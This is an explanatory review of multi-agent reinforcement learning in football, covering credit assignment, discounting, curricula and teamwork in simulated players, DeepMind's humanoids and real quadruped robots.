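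In *Half Field Offense in RoboCup Soccer* (2007), Kalyanakrishnan, Liu and Stone changed the task from keeping possession, known as keepaway, to scoring. Four attackers play against five defenders, including a goalkeeper, in one half of the pitch. The algorithm used for keepaway performed poorly with the rarer rewards and wider choice of actions. The attackers learned faster and played better when they could communicate during training, because each could update its policy more often and more reliably. The improvement came from giving each player more data to learn from rather than from dividing the reward more fairly.

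Matthew Hausknecht later trained deep neural networks on half field offense and reported a lazy agent in that task. It failed to explore after its teammate had learned first.

Full teams took much longer. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning to Full 11 Versus 11 Simulated Robotic Football*, Smit, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023) wrote a 2D simulator that runs faster than RoboCup's. They used one CPU and one GPU to train all 22 players from scratch by self-play, with teammates sharing networks. The trained teams beat various hand-written strategies and won more full games than agents trained with only four players on the pitch, so skills learned in a small game did not transfer completely to a large one.

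### Seven algorithms against the built-in bot

*Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest comparison, testing seven algorithms on six short drills and two full games against the built-in bot. A script controlled the goalkeeper. Each drill lasted at most 400 steps and stopped early if someone scored, the ball went out or the attackers lost it. In the full games, the teams changed ends at half-time, and the players received the team reward for goals plus the bonus for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal.

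Five of the algorithms use a version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change a policy:

- **IPPO**, or independent PPO, trains each player on its own information.
- **MAPPO**, or multi-agent PPO, adds a central value function that uses information about the whole match.
- **HAPPO** and **A2PO** update the players one after another, so that each update can take account of the ones before it.
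- **MAT**, the Multi-Agent Transformer, uses the type of network behind language models to choose all the players' actions centrally, in sequence.

The other two are QMIX and QPLEX, which build the team's value from one value per player. The table gives the percentage of matches or drills won.

| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | HAPPO | A2PO | MAT | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot (two attackers) | 93.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
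| Run, pass and shoot (two attackers) | 73.7 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 58.1 | 68.8 |
| Three attackers against one defender | 91.7 | 90.0 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Corner | 50.4 | 50.5 | 47.9 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 20.0 | 28.8 |
| Counterattack, easy | 85.7 | 88.9 | 78.0 | 80.9 | 89.3 | 57.5 | 43.3 |
| Counterattack, hard | 71.6 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 56.3 | 33.8 |
| Full game, 5 against 5 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
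| Full game, 11 against 11 | 52.7 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Source: Song and colleagues.*

QMIX was second only to MAT in the simplest drill but won no full games. Some of those games may have been draws, but Song and colleagues report that neither QMIX nor QPLEX learned any meaningful behaviour in the full games. Independent PPO, which does not divide the team reward, won almost every five-a-side match and more than half of the eleven-a-side matches. It also did better than MAPPO in both full games, but the eleven-a-side figures average only three training runs, too few to be confident in the seven-point gap.

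### Is dividing credit a waste of effort?

QMIX and QPLEX differ from the winners in several ways besides explicit credit division, and any of these could explain the zeros in the table. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that explicit credit division doesn't help in football.

The most basic difference between QMIX and QPLEX on one side and PPO on the other is how they learn. QMIX and QPLEX are *value-based*, meaning they learn what each action is worth and then take the best one. They are also *off-policy*, meaning they reuse old matches played by earlier versions of the team. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and learns from recent matches. Song and colleagues suspect that value-based methods suffer from the huge number of joint situations and actions. That is a plausible reason for failure, but it doesn't show whether the team reward should be divided.

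The methods were not tuned equally either. Song and colleagues ran QMIX and QPLEX with the code and settings from an earlier paper, whereas they wrote the PPO methods on their own training system and tuned them carefully. All methods played the same number of steps, but nobody knows how well QMIX would have done with similar tuning for a 3,000-step game.

The pattern of failures also suggests that the main obstacle is assigning credit over time, or simply the difficulty of the game, rather than sharing credit among many players. QMIX won 56 to 58% of the counterattack drills while controlling ten outfield players, but won no five-a-side games while controlling four. Only four of the ten players really matter in a counterattack, so the two tasks involve similar numbers of active players. The obvious differences are that the five-a-side game is at least seven times as long and the team has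 to defend as well as attack. The number of players may have some effect too, because QMIX's win rate dropped to 20% in the corner drill, where the whole team is close to the ball.

Independent PPO was also not fully independent, because all the players on a team shared one network in the full games. Sharing a network helps to prevent lazy agents, as it did in Fetch. Players in Google's simulator can also observe almost the whole pitch, so a central value function adds little, which may be why MAPPO had no advantage. The result could be different with a narrower field of view.

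MAT's success doesn't settle the question either. MAT was best in seven of the eight tasks, but it chooses actions centrally as well as training centrally. It takes the first defender's action into account when it chooses the second's, so it can coordinate them directly to cover different posts. Players who decide separately can't do this. A team of separate robots would need fast, reliable communication to coordinate as MAT does.

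HAPPO is a somewhat better test, because it keeps PPO but uses a formula that splits the advantage of a joint action into successive contributions from the players. It won 98.0% of matches at five a side and 52.1% at eleven a side, almost the same as independent PPO. This is mild evidence that dividing credit more finely adds little in these games. But the benchmark did not include COMA, difference rewards or Shapley values, so it did not test most of the ways of dividing credit.

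The opponent, a bot, may also have made dividing credit between players less important. Song and colleagues found that all the successful algorithms learned similar tactics, in which most teammates distracted defenders while one key player broke through and shot. The teams also exploited a weakness in how the bot handles offside. If one good attacker can beat the bot, a team can win without learning exactly what the other nine contributed. An opponent that could stop a lone attacker would be a harder test of credit assignment.

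### How far ahead the players look

Earlier in 2023, Song, Jiang and colleagues had found that independent PPO was sensitive to a much simpler choice, the discount factor. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), they trained it for the eleven-a-side game with three discount factors, using four random seeds for each. Training was faster and more stable with a discount factor of 1, which means no discounting, than with 0.995 or 0.99. One of the four seeds did especially badly at 0.995.

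The arithmetic shows how different these numbers are over a long match. A goal 1,000 steps away, or 100 seconds of match time, has a present worth of

- 1 with a discount factor of 1
- 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 with 0.995
- 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 with 0.99

Song and colleagues ended each learning segment at a goal, so without discounting, the value of a situation is roughly the chance of scoring next minus the chance of conceding next. If those chances are 60% and 30%, the value is 0.3 whether the next goal is 50 or 1,000 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.995, the value is 0.23 at 50 steps but only 0.002 at 1,000, so the learner gets almost no signal from a pass that improves the team's long-term prospects.

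The researchers attribute this to unstable value estimates. With the lower discount factors, the estimates swung widely during a match, with large gaps between successive ones. In their account, a team mostly concedes goals early in training, so the value function came to give conceding too much weight, and the players became too pessimistic to improve. To test this, the researchers reduced the penalty for conceding in the seed that had failed at 0.995. The team then learned to beat the bot, fastest when the penalty was 0.2 instead of 1. They note that the lower penalty may also have helped because all-out attack works well against this bot, so a team loses little by giving defence less weight.

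Errors in the value function matter so much because PPO relies on it for nearly all long-range credit. The version used here adds up later surprises, meaning steps at which the team's prospects turned out better or worse than expected, but gives less weight to more distant ones:

Advₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

where δ is the surprise r + γV(after) − V(before) and λ was 0.95. Even with γ = 1, a surprise 100 steps later has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. A pass ten seconds before a goal can therefore earn credit only if the value function recognises, soon after the pass, that the team's position has improved.

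The later benchmark nevertheless used a discount factor of 0.995 for the PPO methods in its full games. In the earlier study, with a discount factor of 1, independent PPO reached an average win rate of 80% in the eleven-a-side game, compared with 52.7% in the benchmark. The earlier run also used a different reward and probably about twice as many training steps. The 27-point difference from settings and training time is almost twice the 14-point gap between the best and worst PPO methods in the benchmark, so small differences between algorithms in such a table are weak evidence of which idea is better.

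Rare rewards caused a different kind of failure in the five-a-side game. When Song and colleagues removed the bonus for moving the ball forward and rewarded only goals, the teams learned to keep possession without attacking, which doesn't win matches. They conceded early in training and seldom scored, so caution looked like the best policy.

### TiZero: one reward for all, and a great deal of practice

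TiZero is the strongest evidence that a team can learn to cooperate without dividing the reward. Lin and colleagues trained its ten outfield players from scratch for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two GPUs, about 90 times as long as a typical eleven-a-side run in the benchmark. Teammates received equal rewards and shared one network, which took each player's number as an input so that its output could differ between players.

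Their change to the learning rule was a *joint objective*. PPO compares the new probability of an action with its old probability. If rᵢ is this ratio for player i, MAPPO limits each rᵢ separately, while TiZero limits the product for the whole team:

r = r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀

Suppose the limit is 1.2, a common choice. Under MAPPO, each player can become 20% more likely to repeat a successful action before the limit removes any reason to go further. If all ten do so, the joint action becomes 1.2¹⁰ times as likely, or about six times. Under the joint objective, the joint action can become only 20% more likely before the limit applies, which is about 1.8% for each player if they all change equally. The joint limit stops all ten players from making large changes at once, each assuming the others will stay roughly the same.

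The joint objective does not divide credit, however. All the players learn from the same team advantage, and at the start of each update, before any policy has changed, the joint objective pushes them in the same direction as MAPPO does. It isn't clear how much it contributed to TiZero's football. The main comparison with MAPPO used a cooking game and a simple world of moving particles, and the joint objective did equally well or better there. In football, Lin and colleagues report that it cut the GPU memory needed from 196 to 121 gigabytes.

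The *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, probably did more to solve the problem of credit over time. At the first of ten levels, the players started close to the opponent's goal against weak opponents. They could score within a few actions, so even clumsy players sometimes did, and could learn which actions had helped. When they did well enough, the starting positions moved further back and the opponents became stronger. By the time the players had to build an attack from their own half, they had already learned to value good positions near the goal.

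After the curriculum, the team played against earlier versions of itself. In one stage, 80% of matches were against the most recent version and the rest against older ones. In the next, TiZero chose each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − p)², where p was its chance of beating that opponent. An opponent it beat half the time came up 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time. TiZero used a discount factor of 0.999, compared with the benchmark's 0.995.

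TiZero also used small shaping rewards. Possession earned 0.0001 per step, so keeping the ball for a whole match was worth only 0.3 of a goal. A successful pass before a goal earned 0.05, and players lost 0.001 for crowding together or leaving the pitch. Most of these rewards encouraged teamwork, but they didn't divide credit among players because the whole team received them.

In matches against a pool of other systems and its own earlier versions, TiZero won 85.0%, drew 8.5% and lost 6.5%. These win rates are not comparable with the benchmark's, because the opponents were different. TiZero averaged 19.2 passes per match, compared with 11.5 for the built-in bot and 7.0 for TiKick, an earlier system trained on recorded matches. It also averaged 1.3 assists per match, about twice as many as TiKick. The passing figures are strong evidence that players who share an equal team reward can learn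 to play together, rather than leaving one attacker to do everything.

### Rewards for individual players

A more direct approach is to reward players for their own actions. Song and colleagues designed such rewards by hand when they moved on from the bot to population-based training. A player could gain a point for scoring, assisting or winning the ball, and lose one for giving it away. In one training run, a team goal had a weight of 5, an individual goal or assist 0.2, and losing the ball 0.05, so the team's result still dominated.

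Rewarding passes proved especially difficult. The players passed more, but most of the extra passes were unnecessary and some gave the ball away. A penalty for losing the ball then discouraged passing altogether. Finding the right balance between the two would have taken too much computation. Song and colleagues had more success when they changed the opponent. Against a team that pressed hard, players learned to pass even with a simple team reward based on goals scored and conceded, because dribblers soon lost the ball and passing became more valuable.

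*Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looks for a safer way to use individual rewards. Each player learns one policy from its individual reward and another from the team reward, and a constraint limits how far the two can differ. The individual policy can guide early exploration while the team policy is still trained on the team's result. In tests that included Google's simulator, this method beat rival methods even when the individual rewards were misleading.

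The experiments with TAR² come closest to the test that the benchmark lacks, because they keep the learning algorithm the same and change only the reward. Kapoor and colleagues used MAPPO throughout the three drills where TAR² did better than the other methods. They held back the usual rewards for goals and progress until the end of each attempt. Splitting the reward equally over all players and steps helped at first, but learning soon levelled off. STAS, an earlier method that also estimates Shapley values, generally came second. The performance of another method, AREL, collapsed in the pass-and-shoot drill.

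The researchers also trained MAPPO with the original rewards, given immediately. TAR² matched or beat the best of these versions, so it made up for the delay they had introduced. This is good evidence that dividing credit helps when feedback arrives late, but weaker evidence that it helps in ordinary football training, where a team usually gets its bonus as soon as it moves the ball forward.

Training was also short, at most three million steps over 30,000 attempts of up to 100 steps each. The benchmark gave its shortest drills ten million steps. Plain MAPPO might have caught up with more training. Kapoor and colleagues also measured reward instead of wins, and a team can earn some of that reward by advancing the ball without scoring.

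### Credit rules written by language models

Some recent work uses a language model's existing knowledge of a task to assign credit. *QLLM* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces QMIX's trained mixing network with a short program. One language model receives a description of the game and writes three candidate programs. The system runs each one and returns any error messages for correction. A second model then chooses the candidate that best fits the description, without access to the candidates' training performance, and the process repeats for three rounds. The final program calculates a weight for each player from the state of the match, and the team value is the weighted sum of the players' values. Only the players' own networks need training.

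In three football drills, QLLM outperformed seven other methods, including QMIX, QPLEX and COMA. In the video game StarCraft, it took about 40% less time than QMIX to complete two million training steps, and writing the program took about 15 minutes per round.

Li and colleagues argue that such a program is easier to understand than a mixing network, and they print the one for the drill with three attackers. When the team has the ball in an attacking position, the program is meant to give the player on the ball a score of 10 × (1 − d), where d is the ball's distance from the goal in units of half the pitch's length. Each teammate gets 1/(1 + its own distance from the goal). The program then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using an exponential formula that greatly magnifies differences. If the ball and both other attackers are 0.4 from the goal, the player on the ball gets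 almost 99% of the weight, and each of the other attackers gets about 0.5%. A decoy run would count for almost nothing, so the language model has reproduced the common human bias of watching the ball and overlooking everyone else.

But the printed program doesn't seem to follow its intended logic. According to the paper's description of the data, the first of three possession numbers is 1 when nobody has the ball. The program treats that 1 as meaning that its own team has the ball. When the team does have the ball, the program therefore uses its formula for defending, which depends only on each player's distance from the ball. With two other attackers 0.2 away and the goalkeeper 1.7 away, the weights are about 31% for the player on the ball, 26% for each of the other attackers and 17% for the goalkeeper.

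If this is the program that Li and colleagues ran, the winning rule split credit almost equally, much like VDN's simple sum, and their explanation of why it worked is wrong. The second language model was supposed to check the candidates against the task description, and it missed the mistake. But a human can find it in a few minutes, which would be impossible with the weights of a trained mixing network.

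Another approach replaces the hand-written reward formula with a language model's judgement. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), GPT-4o ranks situations in a task where agents clear rubble and rescue victims, and the system turns these rankings into potential-based rewards for each agent. In one example, an agent earned a reward for turning towards the right target before it had rescued anyone, and received a penalty when its teammate made progress while it did nothing special. That penalty could discourage lazy agents in a rescue, where there is always something useful to do. In football, it might penalise a defender for staying in position while a striker scores.

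These 2025 results do not overturn the benchmark. QLLM improved on other value-based methods in short drills, but Li and colleagues did not test it in a full game or compare it with PPO, which was already ahead of QMIX in most drills. TAR² improved on a PPO method, but only with delayed rewards and attacks of at most 100 steps. To find out whether dividing credit wins matches, researchers would need to train the same PPO team with and without dividing credit, for the same number of full games, against an opponent that a single attacker can't beat.

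## How did simulated footballers move from chasing the ball to playing as a team?

In two DeepMind studies of two-a-side football, teammates began by chasing the ball together and later learned to spread out and pass. The first study used simple bodies without legs, and the second used humanoids that had to learn to stand up before they could play. In both, the opponents were also learning agents, so defenders improved along with attackers, unlike Google's built-in bot, which one good attacker can beat.

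### Thirty-two players and changing teammates

In the 2019 study, Liu and colleagues trained a population of 32 agents, each with its own neural networks and learning from its own experience. For every match, the system drew four agents at random and split them into two teams of two, so an agent's teammate changed from match to match. Agents had to infer who the other players were from how they moved, which made memory useful. Agents that could remember the match so far played as well as a set of evaluation teams after 22 billion steps, while agents without memory took 35 billion.

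Each agent had four sources of reward: goals scored, goals conceded, its own speed towards the ball, and the ball's speed towards the opponent's goal. It learned to maximise the expected value of

J = Σⱼ αⱼ (rⱼ,₀ + γⱼ rⱼ,₁ + γⱼ² rⱼ,₂ + …)

where j runs over the four rewards. Each reward has its own weight αⱼ and its own discount factor γⱼ.

Separate discount factors for different rewards let players learn to plan further ahead without making it more valuable to chase the ball. A player makes 20 decisions a second and earns a small reward at each one while running at the ball. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a constant reward of 1 per step has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. With 0.995, a goal seven seconds away keeps half its value, and seven seconds is long enough to connect a pass with a goal. But if the same factor applied to the reward for running at the ball, that reward's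 total value would rise tenfold, to 200.

Population-based training adjusted the weights and discount factors according to match results. Each agent had an Elo rating, as chess players do, which predicted its chance of beating another agent. From time to time, the system compared an agent with another chosen at random. If the first agent's expected win rate was below 47%, the system replaced its networks with copies of the other's. The agent also had a 50% chance of copying each of the other's settings, and each setting then had a 10% chance of changing at random. An agent that earned plenty of reward for running but lost its matches would therefore soon have its networks replaced.

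The weight on running to the ball soon fell relative to the other rewards, and agents came to consider that reward only over the next few moments. They planned further and further ahead for goals and for moving the ball forward. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to zero early in training and grew again towards the end, so the agents learned to score first and to defend later. This fits what Song and colleagues found in Google's simulator, where a training run that had failed succeeded with a smaller penalty for conceding.

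Agents with separate discount factors learned faster and achieved the highest rating in a tournament between the trained teams. But against the fixed evaluation teams, they ended up somewhat weaker than similar agents with a single discount factor.

Changing teammates also helped to divide credit between agents. A weak agent's rating rises when it wins alongside a strong one, but over many matches all the agents have a similar mix of partners, so differences in rating mostly reflect what each agent contributed. Player A learned the value of its pass in the three-player attack through the same kind of averaging. However, a rating covers an agent's whole record, so it can't identify which run or pass helped.

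The players' behaviour changed along with their rewards. At first, they ran towards the ball faster and faster, and teammates spent more time less than 5 metres apart. Both trends later reversed. The total number of passes hardly changed, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance. In one recurring move, a player crossed the ball from the sideline to a teammate in the centre, who often turned in advance to receive it.

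Liu and colleagues tested whether players took account of their teammates. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. The researchers counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds of play, across 100 attempts. After 5 billion steps of training, the player completed 0 or 31 passes, depending on which side the teammate was on, and opponents made 100 or 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, the player completed 76 or 56 passes, and opponents made 24 or 27 interceptions. In one example, the teammate passed the ball straight back, like a one-two in human football. The test followed a single agent in a situation that favoured passing, but the change is much too large to be chance.

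### Teaching a humanoid to play

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) replaced the simple bodies with humanoids. A version appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2022. Each player had to choose a target position for each of 56 joints about 33 times a second. Players could now collide. The ball bounced back from the edge of the pitch, so play seldom stopped. A humanoid that moves its joints at random falls over before it can score, so the researchers divided training into three stages.

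The first stage taught human-like movement. The researchers cut an hour and three-quarters of motion-capture recordings of people acting out football scenes into 1,245 snippets, and trained a separate policy to imitate each one. The recordings included no data on the ball. About 100 snippets included dives, slide tackles or players getting up, which the researchers expected to help humanoids recover from falls.

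They then trained a single network to reproduce all these movements from a list of 60 numbers, which they call a *motor intention*. The numbers specify roughly what the body should do over the next few moments, and the network turns them into joint positions. The network stayed fixed for the rest of training, and players chose the 60 numbers instead of controlling their joints directly, so even random choices were more likely to produce humanlike movement.

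In the second stage, agents practised four drills alone. They followed a moving target, dribbled the ball after one, tried to score within three touches, and kicked the ball to a distant spot within a few seconds. The researchers took the best agent from each drill and trained another policy to imitate that agent without seeing the target. The resulting policy, a *drill prior*, might dribble well but in no particular direction, so it could be useful anywhere on the pitch.

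The third stage consisted of two-a-side matches in a population of 16 agents. It lasted 80 billion steps, or six weeks. Each player learned to maximise

match rewards − λ × D(π ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄)

where π is the player's policy, μ₁ to μ₄ are the drill priors, and the weights β add up to 1. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical. Population-based training set λ and the β weights, as well as the weights and discount factors of the match rewards.

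The second term keeps players close to useful movements without forcing them to do everything at once. In general,

D(π ‖ mixture) ≤ D(π ‖ μᵢ) − log βᵢ

for every drill i. With four equal weights, −log(1/4) is about 1.39. A player that moves exactly as in the dribbling drill therefore has a divergence of at most 1.39, however little it resembles the other three priors. It can dribble now and shoot a second later. In an hour of recorded play, the players' movements were usually closest to the following drill, but around a kick they moved closer to the three drills that use the ball.

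The agents in this study also learned from their own experience, without central training. But the two players on a team were copies of the same agent, whereas the 2019 study mixed different agents. The copies acted separately and could see only parts of each other's bodies, but they had exactly the same skills and habits.

### From crowding to passing

For about the first 24 hours of training, or 1.5 billion steps, the humanoids mainly learned to move and win the ball. After six hours they could recover from 80% of their falls. Teammates increasingly crowded round the ball because each tried to win it. Then they began to spread out, and over the following weeks they began to share the work.

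| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Fell during the first day | Above 0.85 |
| Ball's influence on a player, relative to the teammate's | 40 times | Under 5 times |
| Ball's influence, relative to either opponent's | 700 times | About 10 times |
| Share of touches that were passes of 5 metres or more | Low | 6% |
| Share of passes that travelled 10 metres or more | Under 20% after one day | About 40% |
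| Passing probe | Below 50% | 60% |

*Source: Liu and colleagues.*

*Division of labour* measures how well teammates avoid crowding. It is

1 − (share of time both players are within 2 metres of the ball) / (share of time at least one is)

If at least one player is near the ball half the time, and both are near it 5% of the time, the score is 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9. A score above 0.85 means that when at least one player was near the ball, both were there less than 15% of the time. The paper also loosely describes the score as the share of all playing time when exactly one player is near the ball. That definition would give 0.45 in the same example, so comparing scores requires knowing which formula was used.

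The score doesn't distinguish a useful teammate from an idle one. If one player chases the ball while the other lies on the ground at the far end of the pitch, the team scores a perfect 1. This is probably why the score was higher at the start of training, when players could barely move, than a day later. The researchers needed other measures to find out whether the second player was doing anything useful.

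*Counterfactual policy divergence* measures how much a player's choices depend on one object, such as the ball or a teammate. The researchers took a situation s, moved only that object to a random place to make a new situation s′, and calculated

D(π(s′) ‖ π(s))

averaged over many situations and new positions. Suppose a player is equally likely to run left or right. If moving the ball raises the chance of running left to 90%, the divergence is 0.37. If moving the teammate raises it to only 57%, the divergence is 0.01, which makes the ball's influence nearly 40 times as large. For the ratio to fall to 5, moving the teammate would have to raise the chance to about 69%. Divergence grows faster than the change in behaviour, so a factor of 40 sounds more extreme than it is.

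The fall from 40 to under 5 still reflects a real change, because the teammate's influence rose substantially. However, a player can react to a teammate without cooperating, since it might only be trying to avoid a collision. In the 2019 study, the teammate's position also began to matter more after about 5 billion steps, just as teammates started to spread out. For part of the training, it mattered more than either opponent's position, as one would expect if players were learning to use a teammate and not just to avoid obstacles.

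The passing figures are easier to interpret, but they depend on how the researchers defined a pass. They counted any two consecutive touches by teammates if the ball travelled at least 5 metres, so a lucky clearance could count. But a share of 6% understates how often players passed, because a dribbling player touches the ball many times before passing.

*Off-ball scoring opportunity* comes from the analysis of human football and measures how well a player is positioned to receive a pass and score. For each place on the pitch, it multiplies three probabilities:

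- that the ball goes there next
- that the player would control it there
- that a shot from there would score.

If these are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the opportunity is their product, 0.018. Liu and colleagues calculated the opportunity at the place where a teammate received a pass, and found that it rose considerably during training.

Better positioning may explain only part of that rise. For each stage of training, the researchers made separate estimates of the players' running speed, passing speed and chance of scoring from each distance, so a player that learns to run faster or shoot better can get a higher score on this measure while standing in the same place. The measure also covers only completed passes, so it leaves out good runs that a teammate ignored.

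The humanoids' passing probe resembled the earlier one, with the receiver on one wing and two defenders in the centre, but the researchers measured only the direction of the kick. A player scored 1 for kicking the ball forwards towards the receiver's side, 0 for kicking it forwards towards the other side, and 0.5 if it kicked backwards or a defender reached the ball first. A player that ignored its teammate would average 50%, so the humanoids' 60% is a modest result. The 2019 players, which had simpler bodies, gave stronger evidence of deliberate passing, perhaps because they could aim the ball more easily.

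The researchers also examined the players' value functions. They imagined the ball travelling in different directions and checked whether a player's value function predicted more goals when the ball travelled towards the receiver's wing. The correlation between the ball's direction and the predicted goals was negative for roughly the first ten hours, but eventually reached 0.2 to 0.4 for both the passer and the receiver. Players therefore learned that a teammate with the ball could be valuable, even though they often failed to act on it.

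All three independently trained populations reached similar playing strength. But the detailed behaviour figures come from the three strongest agents in a single population, so they don't show how much teamwork varies between training runs.

### Was the teamwork rewarded?

Liu and colleagues say that their rewards for intermediate events do not directly encourage coordination, and they suggest that teamwork came from the pressure to win. This is mostly right for passing and positioning, but not for spreading out, because an appendix to the paper says that only the player closest to the ball on each team earned the reward for running towards it.

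Suppose two teammates are 5 and 8 metres from the ball, and both run towards it at 3 metres a second. The 2019 rule would give each of them a reward of 3 before weighting, while the 2021 rule would give 3 to the closer player and nothing to the other. The farther player has much less reason to join the chase under the 2021 rule, so the designers built part of the division of labour into the reward.

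This rule can't be the whole explanation, because crowding increased for a day while it was in force. A player can still earn the reward by overtaking its teammate, and players who keep falling over give each other many chances to do that. But the reward still mattered. When the researchers broke down a trained player's value estimates during one attack, the reward for running to the ball as the closest player made up the largest part overall. The rewards for moving the ball forward and for scoring became important around kicks.

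The rule also offers a simple explanation for a finding about the players' memory. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect features of the match, including whether a player was its team's closest to the ball. For that feature, accuracy was 65% using the player's raw observations and 88% using its memory. Liu and colleagues point out that players arguably need this information to divide labour. But they also need it to predict their own reward, so the result is weak evidence that they learned it in order to cooperate.

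The 2019 study is a better test because it rewarded every player for running to the ball, which encouraged crowding. Teammates still spread out once that reward carried less weight. Its weight fell because the training method copied winning agents, and agents that relied less on the reward won more matches. Nobody had to specify that players should keep apart, but copying the winners indirectly rewarded it.

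Both studies also rewarded players when the ball moved towards the opponent's goal. A long forward pass earned this reward whether or not a teammate received it, so a rise in long passes might partly reflect a habit of kicking the ball upfield. The probes are more convincing because they tested whether players adjusted their kicks to a teammate's position, which no reward directly encouraged.

Using two copies of one agent made cooperation easier. When an agent learned to run into space, its teammate learned it too, so passing immediately became more useful. Neither player could learn more slowly than the other and become a lazy agent. Selfish play was also less likely to survive, since an agent could not win by relying on a more generous partner. The humanoid study is good evidence that players can learn teamwork with bodies that are hard to control, but its teammates were copies, so the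 2019 study is better evidence about cooperation between separate learners. Even in the 2019 study, all the teammates came from one population, and neither study tested cooperation with complete strangers.

### What happened when players were paid to pass

If teamwork wins matches, rewarding it directly might seem a good way to speed up learning. Liu and colleagues tested this as part of an *ablation study*, in which researchers add or remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. They trained three populations of 16 humanoids under each of four schemes:

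- The standard scheme used the drill priors, the goal rewards, and the rewards for running to the ball and moving it forward. It produced the strongest players.
- A second scheme kept the drill priors but rewarded only goals scored and conceded. Players learned to score but moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall.
- A third removed the drill priors. Players rolled along the ground or fell on the ball to move it, and played poorly.
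- A fourth added two rewards for teamwork to the standard scheme, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for controlling more of the pitch by spreading out. Players performed reasonably well but were generally weaker than under the standard scheme.

Among the best agents, those trained with the teamwork rewards moved the ball towards the opponent's goal about 30% more slowly than those trained without them. Most other measured behaviour was similar, and the rewards did not clearly improve how players moved or handled the ball.

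One likely reason is that the rewards conflicted. If a player kicks the ball sideways to a teammate at 10 metres a second, it earns the full reward for kicking towards a teammate but almost nothing for moving the ball towards goal. A good player would make that pass only when it led to a better attack. The extra reward can make the pass worthwhile even when the player could have gone forward.

Population-based training could have corrected this by reducing the new weights to zero, which would have restored the standard scheme. Liu and colleagues suggest that it struggled because the two new rewards added two weights and two discount factors to adjust. A population of 16 could try only a few combinations at a time. A larger population might have done better, so the experiment doesn't show that every reward for teamwork is harmful.

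Passing rewards also led to needless passes in Google's simulator, although Song and colleagues report this from experience and give no figures. Google's footballers have a pass command, while the humanoids had to produce a pass by moving their whole body, so the reward probably caused the problem in both cases, not the difficulty of kicking the ball.

Song and colleagues trained a team to press hard by rewarding it for staying close to opponents. Google's footballers learned to pass more usefully when they played against that team. In DeepMind's studies, the improving population of players may have had the same effect, since dribbling alone works less often as defenders get better.

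Across the humanoid populations, agents that passed more often and over longer distances also had higher Elo ratings. This does not prove that passing caused the wins, because an agent that can run, balance and kick well will find it easier both to pass and to score alone. To isolate the effect of passing, researchers would have to prevent equally skilled players from passing and see how many more matches they lost.

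### Teammates on real robots

In earlier matches between real legged robots with learned tactics, each robot played alone against one opponent. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) added a teammate. They trained two four-legged attackers against one defender in simulation, then transferred the policies to real robots.

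Like the humanoids, the four-legged robots learned to move before they learned to play. Separate policies learned to walk, dribble and kick. A higher-level policy then chose one of these skills and a direction five times a second. Against a stationary opponent, this arrangement won 98.3% of games, compared with 37.5% for a single policy that controlled the joints directly. The robots also had a skill for stopping an incoming pass, which they tried early in training but later abandoned because it was quicker to dribble or kick the ball straight away.

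Attackers and defenders took turns learning. While one side trained, it faced a random selection of all the policies the other side had saved so far. When its win rate plus half its draw rate passed a set threshold, the other side began to train. Facing old defenders as well as new ones helped the attackers keep several tactics. They learned to pass against some defenders and run alone against others. Later in training, one attacker waited with the ball to draw the defender closer while its teammate moved into position for a pass. Later still, one attacker blocked the defender's path so that its teammate could get behind the defender.

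Su and colleagues say they gave no explicit reward for coordinated behaviour. But as in the humanoid study, only the teammate closest to the ball earned a reward for approaching it. Robots also lost reward for getting too close to one another, and this penalty had ten times the weight of the approach reward. The rewards again discouraged crowding and left the players to discover passing. The two attackers also shared one network, and central training gave them more help than DeepMind's players had.

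The attackers' success depended partly on where they started. Against a simple defender that always chased the ball, they won 89.2% of 1,000 simulated games from their usual starting area. When they started from a wider area that included unfamiliar positions, they won 68.9%. Widening the defender's starting area caused a smaller drop, to 81.9%. The attackers still won most games in both cases, so they had not just memorised one move.

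Three robots then played on a pitch of 10 by 8 metres. Each found the ball with its own laser scanner, broadcast its position to the others and made its own decisions. In one attack, the first robot passed to the second, which scored against the ball-chasing defender. In another game, a robot passed to a human teammate, who scored. These examples show that a learned pass can work outside a simulator. But Su and colleagues don't report how often real attacks succeeded, so readers can't compare the robots' reliability with the simulated results.

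The German team B-Human took a different approach in RoboCup's new league for real humanoids, which is separate from the 3D simulation league. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning but followed hand-written rules for positions and passing. In 2026 the team won all its three-a-side and five-a-side matches in the league's Middle Division competitions. At RoboCup that year, it played HTWK Robots in the first eleven-a-side match between humanoids.

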